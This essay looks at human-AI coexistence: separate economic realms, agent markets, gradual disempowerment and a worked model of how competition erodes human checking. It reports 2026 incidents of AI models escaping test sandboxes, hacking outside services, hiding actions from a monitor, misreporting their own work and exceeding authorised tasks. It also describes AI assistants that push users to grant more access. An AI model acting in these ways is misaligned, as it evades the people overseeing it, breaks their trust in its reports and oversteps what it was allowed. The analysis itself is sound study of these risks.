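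In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) puts both realms on Earth. His AIs are brain emulations, or ems. Engineers make an em by scanning a human brain and running a model with the same connections on a fast computer. The em thinks like the person they scanned, and anyone with spare hardware can copy it. Once ems are cheap, they take nearly all the jobs, and competition pushes their wages down to little more than the cost of running them. They crowd into a few very dense cities, where cooling pipes fill about half the volume and may carry away water close to boiling.

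Humans live far from these cities, on income from their investments. They are connected to the em economy through capital and legal claims, and can no longer sell their labour. Their share of all wealth falls, but their total wealth rises fast because the em economy doubles every few weeks. Anyone who has no assets when the ems arrive would have to rely on other people's generosity.

Hanson calls the humans marginalized, which Bryan Caplan, also an economist, calls a bizarre use of the word in a 2016 Econlib post. They disagree partly about what counts as marginalized. Hanson's humans have money and most of the planet's surface, but the decisions that shape the economy happen in cities they cannot usefully visit. They may not keep the surface for long. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says the ems would leave the rest of Earth to humans "at least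 for a while", and his rough extrapolation from earlier eras suggests the whole em era would last only a year or two.

A year or two is a long time for an em. The typical em runs 1,000 times faster than a human, so it experiences about 42 days in one human hour. A network delay of 0.1 seconds feels like 100 seconds. The em waits 83 minutes for a person who takes five seconds to answer a question, and about eleven months for one who sleeps for eight hours before answering.

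Such minds have reason to deal mainly with fast minds nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. Two minds can talk naturally if a signal can go out and back within their reaction time. The greatest distance that allows this is

d = c × r / (2s)

where c is the speed of light, r is the reaction time as the mind experiences it, and s is how many times faster than a human it runs. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a speed of 1,000, d is 300,000 km/s × 0.1 s / 2,000, or 15 kilometres, which matches the limit Hanson gives. At human speed the same formula gives 15,000 kilometres, enough for a conversation between most pairs of cities on Earth. At a million times human speed it gives 15 metres, roughly the size of a house. Light in glass fibre is about a third slower, so real networks would shrink all of these distances.

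Hanson also expects speeds to cluster, with each common speed about eight times the next one down, so cities may divide into fast and slow regions. High mental speeds also make Moravec's colonies less plausible, because a three-day flight to the Moon would feel like more than eight years to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, and a message there and back would seem to take 43 minutes. Hanson therefore expects ems to have little interest in space travel.

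However, speed would separate ems from humans less than these figures suggest. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so a fast em could run a copy of itself at human speed for a thousandth of the price to deal with people. An em company could staff a whole office for human customers at the cost of one fast worker. Fast minds would mostly talk to each other, but their speed would not stop them from doing business with humans.

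Today's agents resemble ems only slightly. A model that writes 75 words a second is 30 times as fast as a person who speaks 150 words a minute, so in a delay of 0.1 seconds it could write about as many words as the person could say in three seconds. It also stops constantly while web pages load, tests finish or a person approves the next step. Between requests it computes nothing, so a long wait does not feel long to it, even if it misses a deadline. An agent therefore has little reason to prefer partners in the same city.

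Automated trading comes closer to a separate realm. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that trading programs respond to the market in fractions of a second, faster than any human can react. Trading firms pay to keep their computers in the same building as the exchange's to reduce delay. But these programs are far simpler than an em and pursue the goals of the firms that run them.

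### Land with different owners

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes a "libertarian utopia" that divides the Earth into machine-only, mixed and human-only zones. People in the mixed zones live among AIs, cyborgs and uploads, which are human minds running as software. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) describes the scenario's principle as peaceful coexistence through property rights. In most of the eleven other scenarios in *Life 3.0*, one side rules, people disappear or nobody builds a superintelligence.

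The main thing people can still sell to the machines is land, which becomes extremely expensive in the mixed zones. Most landowners there sell a small part of their land in return for a guaranteed income for themselves and their descendants forever. They no longer have to work, and machine-made goods are cheap. Tegmark acknowledges that because property is the only sacred principle in this world, nothing prevents other people from living in squalor or indentured servitude. A family that was renting its home when the AIs arrived would have no land to sell.

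Tegmark also doubts that the zones would last, even if the AIs respected property rights. Those rights can protect owners from theft, but they don't prevent the zones from shrinking through sales. AIs with superhuman powers of persuasion could buy the land piece by piece. They could encourage people in the human-only zones to campaign for the right to sell, and a parent who opposed all dealings with machines might still sell a field to save a sick child. Birth rates might also fall among people who are busy and well entertained, until humanity died out within a few millennia.

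### AIs that nobody can predict

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram (2023) argues in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* that the barrier between humans and AIs is the limit of what people can understand. His argument rests on computational irreducibility, which means that the only way to learn what some systems will do, even those with simple rules, is to run them through every step. If AIs carry out computations of this kind, a person can know all their rules and still be unable to foresee the results.

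If people write a constitution for AIs and let them run much of the world under it, it will have consequences that nobody intended. Legislators can repair a human law when it produces a bad result, but a fully automatic system would keep applying its rules, with no way to recognise the result as an error. Wolfram expects the "civilization of AIs" to become an "independent stratum" that people have to take as it is. They would live beside it as they live beside nature, with partial forecasts and the occasional AI equivalent of a hurricane. He admits that people have had a very long time to adapt to nature and would be starting from scratch with AIs.

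These realms are separate only in a limited sense. AIs might run the central bank and the infrastructure, so their decisions would affect every part of human life. People would supply the original principles and then adjust to the results.

Wolfram's smaller example is closer to two parties that each have their own affairs. He imagines a bot that no longer has an identifiable owner, makes friends on social media and pays its running costs from donations and advertising. Deleting the bot would hurt its friends, though it might not hurt the bot itself. If the bot started doing harm, people would need some form of justice for bots, and soon a whole legal system for them.

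Wolfram also expects many AIs to coexist with no single winner, because for any achievement, some possible program exceeds the best one so far. This is a weak reason for confidence, since a program that doesn't exist yet has no hardware to run on and cannot restrain the strongest one that does exist. Wolfram himself sees a danger now, while AI is concentrated in a few systems and a balance among many has not had time to form.

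### Markets for agents

Tomašev and colleagues consider a nearer possibility, which they call a "sandbox economy": a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Suppose two people's assistants are trying to book the same holiday flat for the same dates. One gives way and receives a payment in a currency for agents, which it later spends on a request that matters more to its user. Agents could make thousands of such deals before either user noticed one.

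Tomašev and colleagues classify economies of AI agents by whether people designed them or they grew up unplanned as agents spread, and by how well they are sealed off from the human economy. An economy is permeable if it and the human economy affect each other, and impermeable if they do not. A planned, sealed economy could be a safe place for experiments. An unplanned one might also be partly sealed, if agents and humans found it impractical to deal with each other directly. An unplanned, fully permeable one would consist of agents trading in the ordinary economy, which is roughly where the researchers think current trends lead.

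A completely sealed agent economy would be useless because nothing it produced would reach anybody, so the practical question is how much to let through. The usual explanation of the 2010 flash crash is that automated trading set off a sudden collapse in share prices, and a similar accident among agents could spread to wages and savings. The researchers suggest giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money. Automated overseers would watch the market and freeze suspicious transactions, and human experts would decide only the hardest cases.

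No single institution can keep the human and AI realms separate. A bank that refused to deal with AI agents might lose customers to banks that accepted them, so the separation would last only if the banks, or their regulators, acted together.

Most agents in these markets would act for a user or a company, so they would be far from independent, however much they traded with each other. The paper also discusses schemes in which software would manage energy grids or fleets of robots on its own. Such an AI would have the beginnings of a domain, though people could still have the legal power to take it back.

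### Hard cases

It is hard to say whether AIs have a domain of their own when they run on chips that people own. A carpenter who rents a workshop is independent of the landlord as long as another workshop is available, and the same test works for AIs. Wolfram's bot is independent if it can pay for compute from any of several competing firms, but not if one company owns every suitable data centre, because it then runs only with that company's permission.

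The same applies when humans depend on AIs. A country that imports food is still a country, but the exporter has power over it. Humans keep a realm of their own if they could manage, even badly, without what the AIs produce. In his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, Moravec expects robots to develop their own purposes while also becoming indispensable, since human minds evolved for Stone Age life and cannot handle the complexity of modern society. Formal separation would mean little by then, because people could not manage without the robots.

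An arrangement that one side can end at will is the hardest to classify. In another of Tegmark's scenarios, a benevolent AI dictator divides the Earth into sectors for interests such as art, religion, wildlife and computer games. People can move between sectors, but the AI bans them from building a rival superintelligence, and everyone knows that defying it would be suicidal. These sectors all belong to the AI's realm. But one side's superior strength does not by itself rule out separation, because many small countries are independent even though their neighbours could conquer them. Those neighbours would lose lives, money and trade in a conquest. An arrangement counts as separation if the stronger side would lose something it values by ending it, whether or not that side wants to end it.

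The table applies these tests. The entries are judgements, since none of the proposals was written to answer them.

| | Who controls the hardware | Could people manage without the AIs' output? | Who could end the arrangement at little cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moravec** | The machines, once they are out of reach | With difficulty, because robot companies pay for their retirement | The machines, after they outgrow their own territory |
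| **Hanson** | Firms in the em cities, with humans among the investors | Yes, but they would lose most of their income | Probably the ems |
| **Tegmark** | AIs in the machine zones | Perhaps in the human-only zones | The AIs, unless something makes them respect property |
| **Wolfram** | People at first, then possibly nobody in particular | Probably not, if AIs run the infrastructure | Possibly neither side |
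| **Tomašev and colleagues** | People and companies | Yes, for now | People, if enough of them act together |

People remain more powerful than the AIs only in the agent markets, where the AIs are least independent. In the versions by Moravec, Hanson and Tegmark, the AIs have their own realm and could probably take over the human one too.

### Energy, land and chips

The most serious objection to all of these proposals is that humans and AIs would still draw on the same supply of electricity, land and chips, even with a border between them on a map or a network. If AIs will pay more for electricity than a hospital can, they can drive the hospital out of business without crossing any border or breaking any law.

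Moravec answers that the machines will find more resources elsewhere. Space has far more matter and sunlight than Earth, and machines that live there do not need human farmland. But *Pigs in Cyberspace* also describes the machines using up the empty frontier and then competing by using what they already hold more intensively. Earth is then an obvious reserve. In the interview archived by Elon University, Moravec expects the machines to plunder all the local materials and convert them into more machines. Moving to space therefore postpones the conflict, perhaps for a long time, but does not remove its cause.

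Hanson relies on growth. If the economy doubled every month, it would be 4,096 times as large after a year. Even if the human share fell from all of it to 1%, people would own about 41 times as much as before. They could buy far more of anything the ems make, but the supply of land and sunlight would not have grown. The world now uses about 20 terawatts of power. If that rose in step with the economy, it would pass 80,000 terawatts within the year, or roughly two-thirds of the sunlight Earth absorbs. The heat would reach the retirees however far from the cities they lived. Hanson's ems use much less energy than human brains at the same speed, which would delay the problem. But he also expects em growth to depend more on adding inputs and less on innovation than growth does today, which would bring the problem on sooner.

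Tegmark's libertarian utopia relies on ownership. People who own the land and the power stations get paid when AIs outbid them, so the competition makes them richer. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends the wider idea that liberal institutions can survive radical change. Marx saw real dangers in industrial capitalism and predicted a crisis, but property rights, free contracts and democracy steered the early industrial countries away from the worst outcomes, and wages are now far higher than in his day. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because factory owners in Marx's time needed workers, who could strike and eventually vote. The machines in Tegmark's zones need no workers, so people would have much less to bargain with if the rules began to change. Ownership also helps only people who own something. One remedy would be to give everybody tradeable claims to resources in space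 before any machine gets there, though the claims would have value only if the machines were willing to honour them.

For agent markets, Tomašev and colleagues propose a form of rationing that builds on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user would get the same starting amount of agent currency, which their agents would use to bid for computing power and other scarce resources. Users would have to prove that each account belongs to a real, unique person, so that no one could collect several shares with fake identities. The researchers concede that more capable agents might still bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would need other protection. Because the scheme divides resources among humans, an AI without an owner would get no allowance. It would have to earn its compute, find a person willing to lend it their identity, or steal it.

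## How control can pass from people to AI gradually

The proposals for separate realms mostly describe how humans and AIs might live once AIs have their own domain, with less on how AIs would get one. One route is gradual divergence, in which people hand over decisions one at a time, each for a sensible reason, and later find that they cannot take them back.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how this could end badly. It calls people disempowered if they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. In this account, no AI has to want power or disobey anyone. Each AI could do what its owner asked while the economy, the government and the culture stopped serving people.

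### Why institutions serve people at all

Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee every morning because farmers, shippers and baristas work for wages. The customer has money because somebody pays her to work. Most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%.

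People steer these institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also steer them without trying, because the institutions need their labour and judgment. A government that ruins its workers loses tax revenue, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

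The historian Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education, and two generations later both countries were democracies. But need cannot be the whole explanation, because many governments treat pensioners well even though pensioners do little paid work. Pensioners do have votes and working children, so their case shows only that people who aren't economically useful can fare well while most people around them still are.

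Culture depends on people in a different way. Customs and beliefs, including harmful ones, spread from person to person. But a custom that ruins the community practising it tends to disappear with that community, which limits the damage it can do.

### When the work no longer needs people

If AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still decides what to calculate, whereas an AI might do both. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise during the first part of the transition and collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, people would have the least reason to object while wages are rising, which is also when their objections would be most effective.

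The clearest case is a state funded by taxes on AI profits. Suppose taxes on people's earnings supply 80% of a government's revenue. A strike that stops half of those earnings costs the government 40% of its revenue, so it has to negotiate. If AI companies supply nearly all the revenue and taxes on people's earnings only 5%, the same strike costs it 2.5%. The government also gains less from good schools and a healthy workforce. Elections may continue, but the government has less to lose by ignoring voters or reducing their rights.

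Political scientists have studied something similar in rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Moravec's plan for a human retirement on taxes from robot companies would create such a state. Oil money does not always weaken democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still needs its people's work and taxes. A state that also used AI for its police and army would depend on people even less than an oil state does.

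AI could also make existing bad incentives more effective. Companies already test different versions of their content to find out which one keeps people watching. AI systems could test far more versions and discover weaknesses in viewers that no human designer had noticed. The AI would be working as intended, because the market already rewards keeping people watching.

Cultural patterns have depended on human communities to survive, which limited how much they could harm those communities. AI removes that limit. An early and fairly harmless example is Sydney, the name that Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave itself in early 2023, when it became moody, defensive and sometimes hostile. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, will now adopt the same character after a few lines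 of prompting. The pattern survives partly because machines reproduce it easily. A more harmful pattern could spread in the same way, even if it ruined the people who adopted it.

### How a loss in one system weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can flow between the systems in either direction, so the systems won't necessarily correct each other. If AI made workers poor, voters could elect a government that taxed the companies. But companies that grow rich by replacing workers could use their profits to shape public policy and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades with smoking. The policies they obtained would make them richer.

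Fixing one part of the problem can also shift it to another. Suppose a government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI. This prevents poverty, but citizens now depend on the state for income, while the state no longer depends on them. Voters could ask for more direct control over the government to make up for this, but that would leave the government more exposed to shifts in public opinion, which AI systems may have done much to shape.

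In the milder outcome, people keep their wealth but lose their influence. They might own shares or receive a public income, and the economy might grow quickly, but AI systems would increasingly decide what it produces. Hanson's retirees live roughly like this. In the harsher outcome, people cannot pay for land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Even a large initial share of the wealth may not prevent this. Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, points to the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

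The final step of the argument is that the loss could be permanent and could even lead to extinction. This is the least certain step. People could stay comfortable for a very long time after losing most of their influence, as long as whoever held power wanted them to be comfortable. The humans in Banks's Culture novels live that way. The concern is that the economy could run without anyone in power wanting this, so people would be relying on luck or goodwill.

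A well-aligned AI might warn its owner that the combined result of all this delegation was bad. The owner could believe the warning and still not act on it, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals without changing the overall result. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues do not think aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would be enough.

### Competition and the cost of checking

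The pressure to delegate comes largely from the cost of human attention. Suppose that an AI does a task in one minute and a person needs ten minutes to check the result. A firm that checks everything spends 11 minutes on each task and finishes about 5.5 an hour. A rival that checks one task in ten spends an average of two minutes and finishes 30. The general formula is

N = 60 / (a + q × c)

where N is the number of tasks per hour, a is the AI's time for a task in minutes, c is the time for a check, and q is the share of tasks that the firm checks. The table adds two variations.

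| | Tasks per hour, checking everything | Tasks per hour, checking one in ten | Advantage of checking less |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The AI takes one minute** | 5.5 | 30 | 5.5 times |
| **The AI takes six seconds** | 5.9 | 54.5 | 9.2 times |
| **The AI takes one minute and keeps working during checks** | 6 | 60 | 10 times |

If the AI becomes ten times faster, the careful firm's output rises by only 9%, because its staff were already the bottleneck, while the less careful firm's output rises by 82%. Each improvement in speed therefore widens the gap between them, even if the AI makes as many mistakes as before.

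Mistakes can make up for the difference. Let e be the share of tasks that contain an error, and L the cost of an error that nobody catches, measured in tasks' worth of value. If checks catch every error at no further cost, the firm's net output per hour is

V = N × (1 − (1 − q) × e × L)

In the basic case, the two firms do equally well when e × L is about 0.91. If one task in a hundred contains an error, full checking pays only when an uncaught error costs more than about 91 tasks are worth. If one task in twenty contains an error, the threshold falls to about 18 tasks. Uncaught errors would reach that threshold at a firm that designs aircraft parts, but probably never at one that writes product descriptions.

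The firm compares only the costs it pays itself. If customers or the public bear half the damage, an error in the first case has to do harm worth about 182 tasks before the firm has a reason to check everything. Liability law and insurers can shift that threshold.

The firm that checks less also learns less about its own errors. Suppose one task in a thousand contains a disastrous mistake. If the firm completes 30 tasks an hour and checks three of them, it can expect to find its first disastrous mistake after about 333 hours. By then it has completed around 10,000 tasks and probably let nine other mistakes through. During those weeks, its managers may believe the system is reliable and expand its use.

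The AI's work becomes harder to check as it gets faster, more opaque and more complicated. A proper check starts to take longer than ten minutes, and fewer people may be able to do one, because firms that expect to automate a job stop training people for it. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". If a firm later wants to return to full checking, its checkers may have retired without being replaced.

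Machines could do the checking instead. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, according to Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* (2026). If a machine check added 20% to the time for each task in the example, the firm could check everything and still finish 50 an hour, more than the firm whose staff check one in ten. Checking would then slow a careful firm much less. But people would also be handing oversight to machines, and would need to know whether the monitor works. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

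### Production webs and selection

Competition can also change whom a company deals with. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has described a "production web" of automated companies. Kulveit and colleagues quote the 2023 version, which he wrote with Stuart Russell. In it, companies automate their internal work to operate faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies, which can close a deal sooner. Eventually the companies supply each other in a closed loop and have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. People see this happening but cannot agree on when or how much to slow it down.

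Suppose an automated mine sells ore to an automated smelter, which supplies a factory that builds machines for the mine. The automated smelter answers each offer in seconds, while a competing smelter's human purchasing department takes a day. The competing smelter loses the contract, although nobody decided to exclude people. Critch's later work extends this web of automated companies to all the industries that AIs would need to sustain an economy without humans.

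As long as the mine, the smelter and the factory are owned by people who can spend the profits, part of what the web produces still depends on what humans want. The loop closes completely only if the owners reinvest everything to stay competitive, or if they lose effective control of companies they still own on paper. The second seems more likely, since shareholders in large companies already leave most decisions to managers.

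Dan Hendrycks, another AI researcher, reaches a similar conclusion from evolution. In a 2023 paper he argues that natural selection generally favours selfish species, that these will probably include future AIs, and that the result could be human extinction. This selection can happen even if no AI wants to spread, as long as systems differ, later systems inherit the differences, and some kinds spread more than others. For example, two AI office assistants might work equally well, but one regularly suggests that the customer give it access to more accounts, while the other suggests that the customer could do some tasks without it. After a year the first would probably have more users, and other developers would imitate it.

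However, for now people do most of the selecting. Farmers bred cattle for docility, so manageable cattle spread. Buyers and regulators can similarly reject AI systems that exceed their authority, provided that they can recognise such systems and that refusing them is not too expensive. The checking example shows how both conditions could fail. A firm that checks few tasks cannot easily tell an obedient system from one that only appears obedient. If a firm insists on obedience at any cost, it may go out of business.

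The drivers reinforce one another. Competition rewards firms that delegate to fast AI systems, which produce more work than people can review. Problems then stay hidden for longer, so the firms that delegated most keep growing. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist these pressures to lose their positions to those who do not.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks from AI. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as an AI takeover. An accumulative one builds from smaller harms that weaken society until a further shock, which it might once have survived, causes an irreversible collapse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario as manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and the erosion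 of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights.

A cyberattack on a power grid illustrates the difference. In a society where people trust official announcements and repair crews are well staffed, the power returns after a few days. The same attack could do far more damage after years in which faked videos had destroyed that trust and layoffs had emptied the engineering departments. An investigator would probably blame the attack, even though the earlier harms had made the damage so severe.

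Gradual disempowerment is an accumulative risk, but it doesn't require a collapse. Everything could keep running smoothly while people lost their influence over it. A general collapse would also bring down any AIs that were not self-sufficient, whereas smooth disempowerment would leave AIs with a working economy.

A decisive catastrophe and a gradual loss of control call for different precautions. Testers can examine a single model for its ability to cause a catastrophe, but no test of one model would reveal that half the companies in a country had stopped reading their AI's contracts.

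### How much AI laboratories have delegated

AI companies are a good place to look for early delegation, because they have the strongest models first and compete hard with each other. One sign is that OpenAI's estimates of how many research tasks its agents complete rose sharply between March and October. Many of its employees turn first to GPT-6.2 Sol for technical and other work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the larger GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

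These facts are about work, which is easier to count than control. A laboratory could let AI write nearly all its code and still keep control if people chose the projects and could reject the results. Much more control would pass to AI if it decided which experiments got the computing power, even if that were only one decision in a hundred. OpenAI also produced the estimates and the rating itself, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its models are useful.

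Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures of control, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money these systems spend without supervision. They also want economists to record AI's share of national output separately from labour's and capital's. These figures would help to distinguish a company that uses AI heavily from one that AI largely runs.

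Anthropic has adopted a rule that limits delegation to its models. After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future ones, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes this as a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. The delay gives people time to find some problems, but afterwards the model can do the same research it would have done without the wait.

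Delegation can also be a goal in itself. Lotz cites earlier Axios reporting that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. The view is contested, and Amodei has challenged the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. If the reporting is accurate, some of the people closest to the technology might not see a gradual loss of control as a failure.

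### Would people let it happen?

If people lost control to AI gradually, they would have time to notice and fight back. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that gradual scenarios leave this out. They include positive feedback, in which each loss of control makes the next more likely, but no negative feedback, in which a loss provokes a reaction that slows or reverses the process. Given history, he considers it unlikely that a society would slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition.

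He describes several ways opposition could arise. People act on their beliefs about a technology, whether or not they are accurate. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Workers might similarly blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, or organise against job losses they expect. Once they organise, they can change how companies use the technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

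Countries would also react differently. The European Union has stronger social protection and stricter AI law than the United States, and the Chinese government can tightly control how companies deploy AI. Jedlička therefore expects several paths instead of one worldwide decline. He calls the most drastic possibility a "social singularity", in which people's expectation of superhuman AI becomes strong enough to redirect its development before it exists. People alarmed by a prediction of disempowerment could then act in time to prevent it.

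Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider resistance and give reasons why it might fail. They discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AIs may own. They regard such limits mainly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it. They also expect AI surveillance to make protest harder. But they do not show how strong these effects are compared with the anger of millions of people, and he is right that the outcome depends on this comparison.

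Defenders of the argument can also question his examples. The machine-breakers, as he acknowledges, had little lasting success. Screenwriters could bargain because the studios still needed their scripts, but when an employer no longer needs its workers, a strike only saves it their wages. Relying on differences between countries raises the same problem. If one country accepts slower growth to keep people in charge, another that delegates everything to AI may become richer and stronger, and then put pressure on the first.

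Jedlička expects AI companies, their employees and others who make their living from AI to form a bloc that defends it, perhaps with the support of people who have become attached to AI companions. Conflict between this bloc and opponents of AI could turn violent. He concedes that the authorities might suppress an uprising and so strengthen the existing order, and that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before any revolt interrupted it. He also warns against assuming that societies will escape this danger because they escaped earlier ones.

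People can stop the process most easily while companies and governments still need them. In the model from *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise at first, which would encourage people to wait. But people can act on what they expect, as Jedlička emphasises, so they could move sooner. His criticism is a reason to think a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but some alternatives, such as a violent conflict among humans over AI, could be as bad for the people who live through them.

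### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI companies repeatedly stopped work on their own systems. The first case followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI immediately suspended some research uses of its strongest models and later said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays". In August it disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned runs remained on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Work on products for customers continued.

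On 12 September the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Eight days later, OpenAI discovered that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to look for other ways out. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI reported that the agents had escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet.

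OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Its models now practise on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI considers training frontier models without internet access the responsible approach, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. This change may last longer and matter more than the pause did. But as of a Straits Times report in October, the outside groups METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the problems they had found.

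The decision with the most obvious commercial cost was OpenAI's on 28 September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Here people selected against a system that exceeded its authority, which is the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts.

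The gap lasted about seven weeks. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at a standard developer price 20% below that of GPT-6 Astra, the last version it had released. InfoCity reports that OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters because of the new model's abilities. Whether the delay reduced the risk depends on how much better 6.2 behaves than 6.1, which a high score on professional work does not measure.

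On 30 November Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November until at least January. Amodei stressed that no incident had caused the delay. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had raised about $81 billion on the stock market, which gave it many new shareholders with an interest in speed. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the lost time.

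These decisions count against the strongest version of the competition argument. Companies in a fierce race gave up time and money to stop systems they did not trust, and Anthropic did so without an accident forcing it to. But the companies had some advantages that a society in gradual decline would lack. Each company owned the machines and could identify the model that worried it. The models were in training, in research use or waiting for release, so no hospital or bank had come to depend on them. It would be harder to withdraw an AI that ran the payroll of ten thousand firms.

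Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough, and wants federal law to require testing and a controlled pace from all American developers. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed limits, which could change over time, on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A federal law would reduce the disadvantage of being careful, because domestic rivals would have to be careful too. But Amodei also rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, according to his essay quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. American law cannot slow those states down, so competition with them would continue even if every American company obeyed it.

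## What AI agents do among themselves

The separate realms future requires AIs to have dealings of their own that would continue without anyone directing them. Trading, negotiating or sharing work with other agents does not by itself make an agent part of a society. Several studies have examined what models do when people leave them together, and in the incident behind OpenAI's first pause of 2026, hundreds of agents interacted without anyone having intended it.

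A group of agents can resemble a society at three levels. At the first, agents exchange messages. At the second, they form conventions, which each agent follows because the others do, as drivers keep to one side of the road. At the third, they pursue shared aims that no human set. How much of the behaviour people supplied also matters, since a person can script two programs to greet each other or to declare war on humanity.

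### Why web traffic is a poor measure

Bots now load more web pages than people do, which can look like proof that machines already have their own internet. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare attributed 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026 to bots. *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (Help Net Security) reports that Thales, a French security company, puts automated traffic at 53% for 2025. The gap between the two figures means little, because no company can see the whole web and there is no standard way to count.

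Both figures count a request as automated if a program sent it, no matter who gave the order, so they don't measure how independently agents act. If someone asks an agent to find a cheap flight and it opens 200 pages, the websites record 200 automated requests, although a human made the only real decision.

Most AI traffic, 67.5% by the security firm HUMAN's count, comes from crawlers that collect text to train future models, not from agents. AI traffic also has known owners. PPC Land reports from the same data that, outside a few large companies, dozens of identified bots together produce less than 5% of the volume. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, or about 80-fold, but it is still a tiny percentage of the total, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. An AI that had escaped its owner might send very few requests to avoid attention.

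### Two copies of Claude in conversation

In 2025 Anthropic described conversations between copies of its Claude models in the system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on tests of the new model. The two copies tended to discuss consciousness, thank each other profusely and move on to spiritual themes, sometimes finishing with strings of emojis or near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations drift towards from different starting points. According to Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, the company had not trained the models to do this.

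*Claude 4*, an online primer, states that 90 to 100% of open-ended conversations between the copies reached this state of bliss. That figure is probably too high, because the passages in Nautilus also describe conversations in which the models talked about consciousness and gratitude but did not reach bliss. It may better fit the share of conversations in which the models talked about consciousness.

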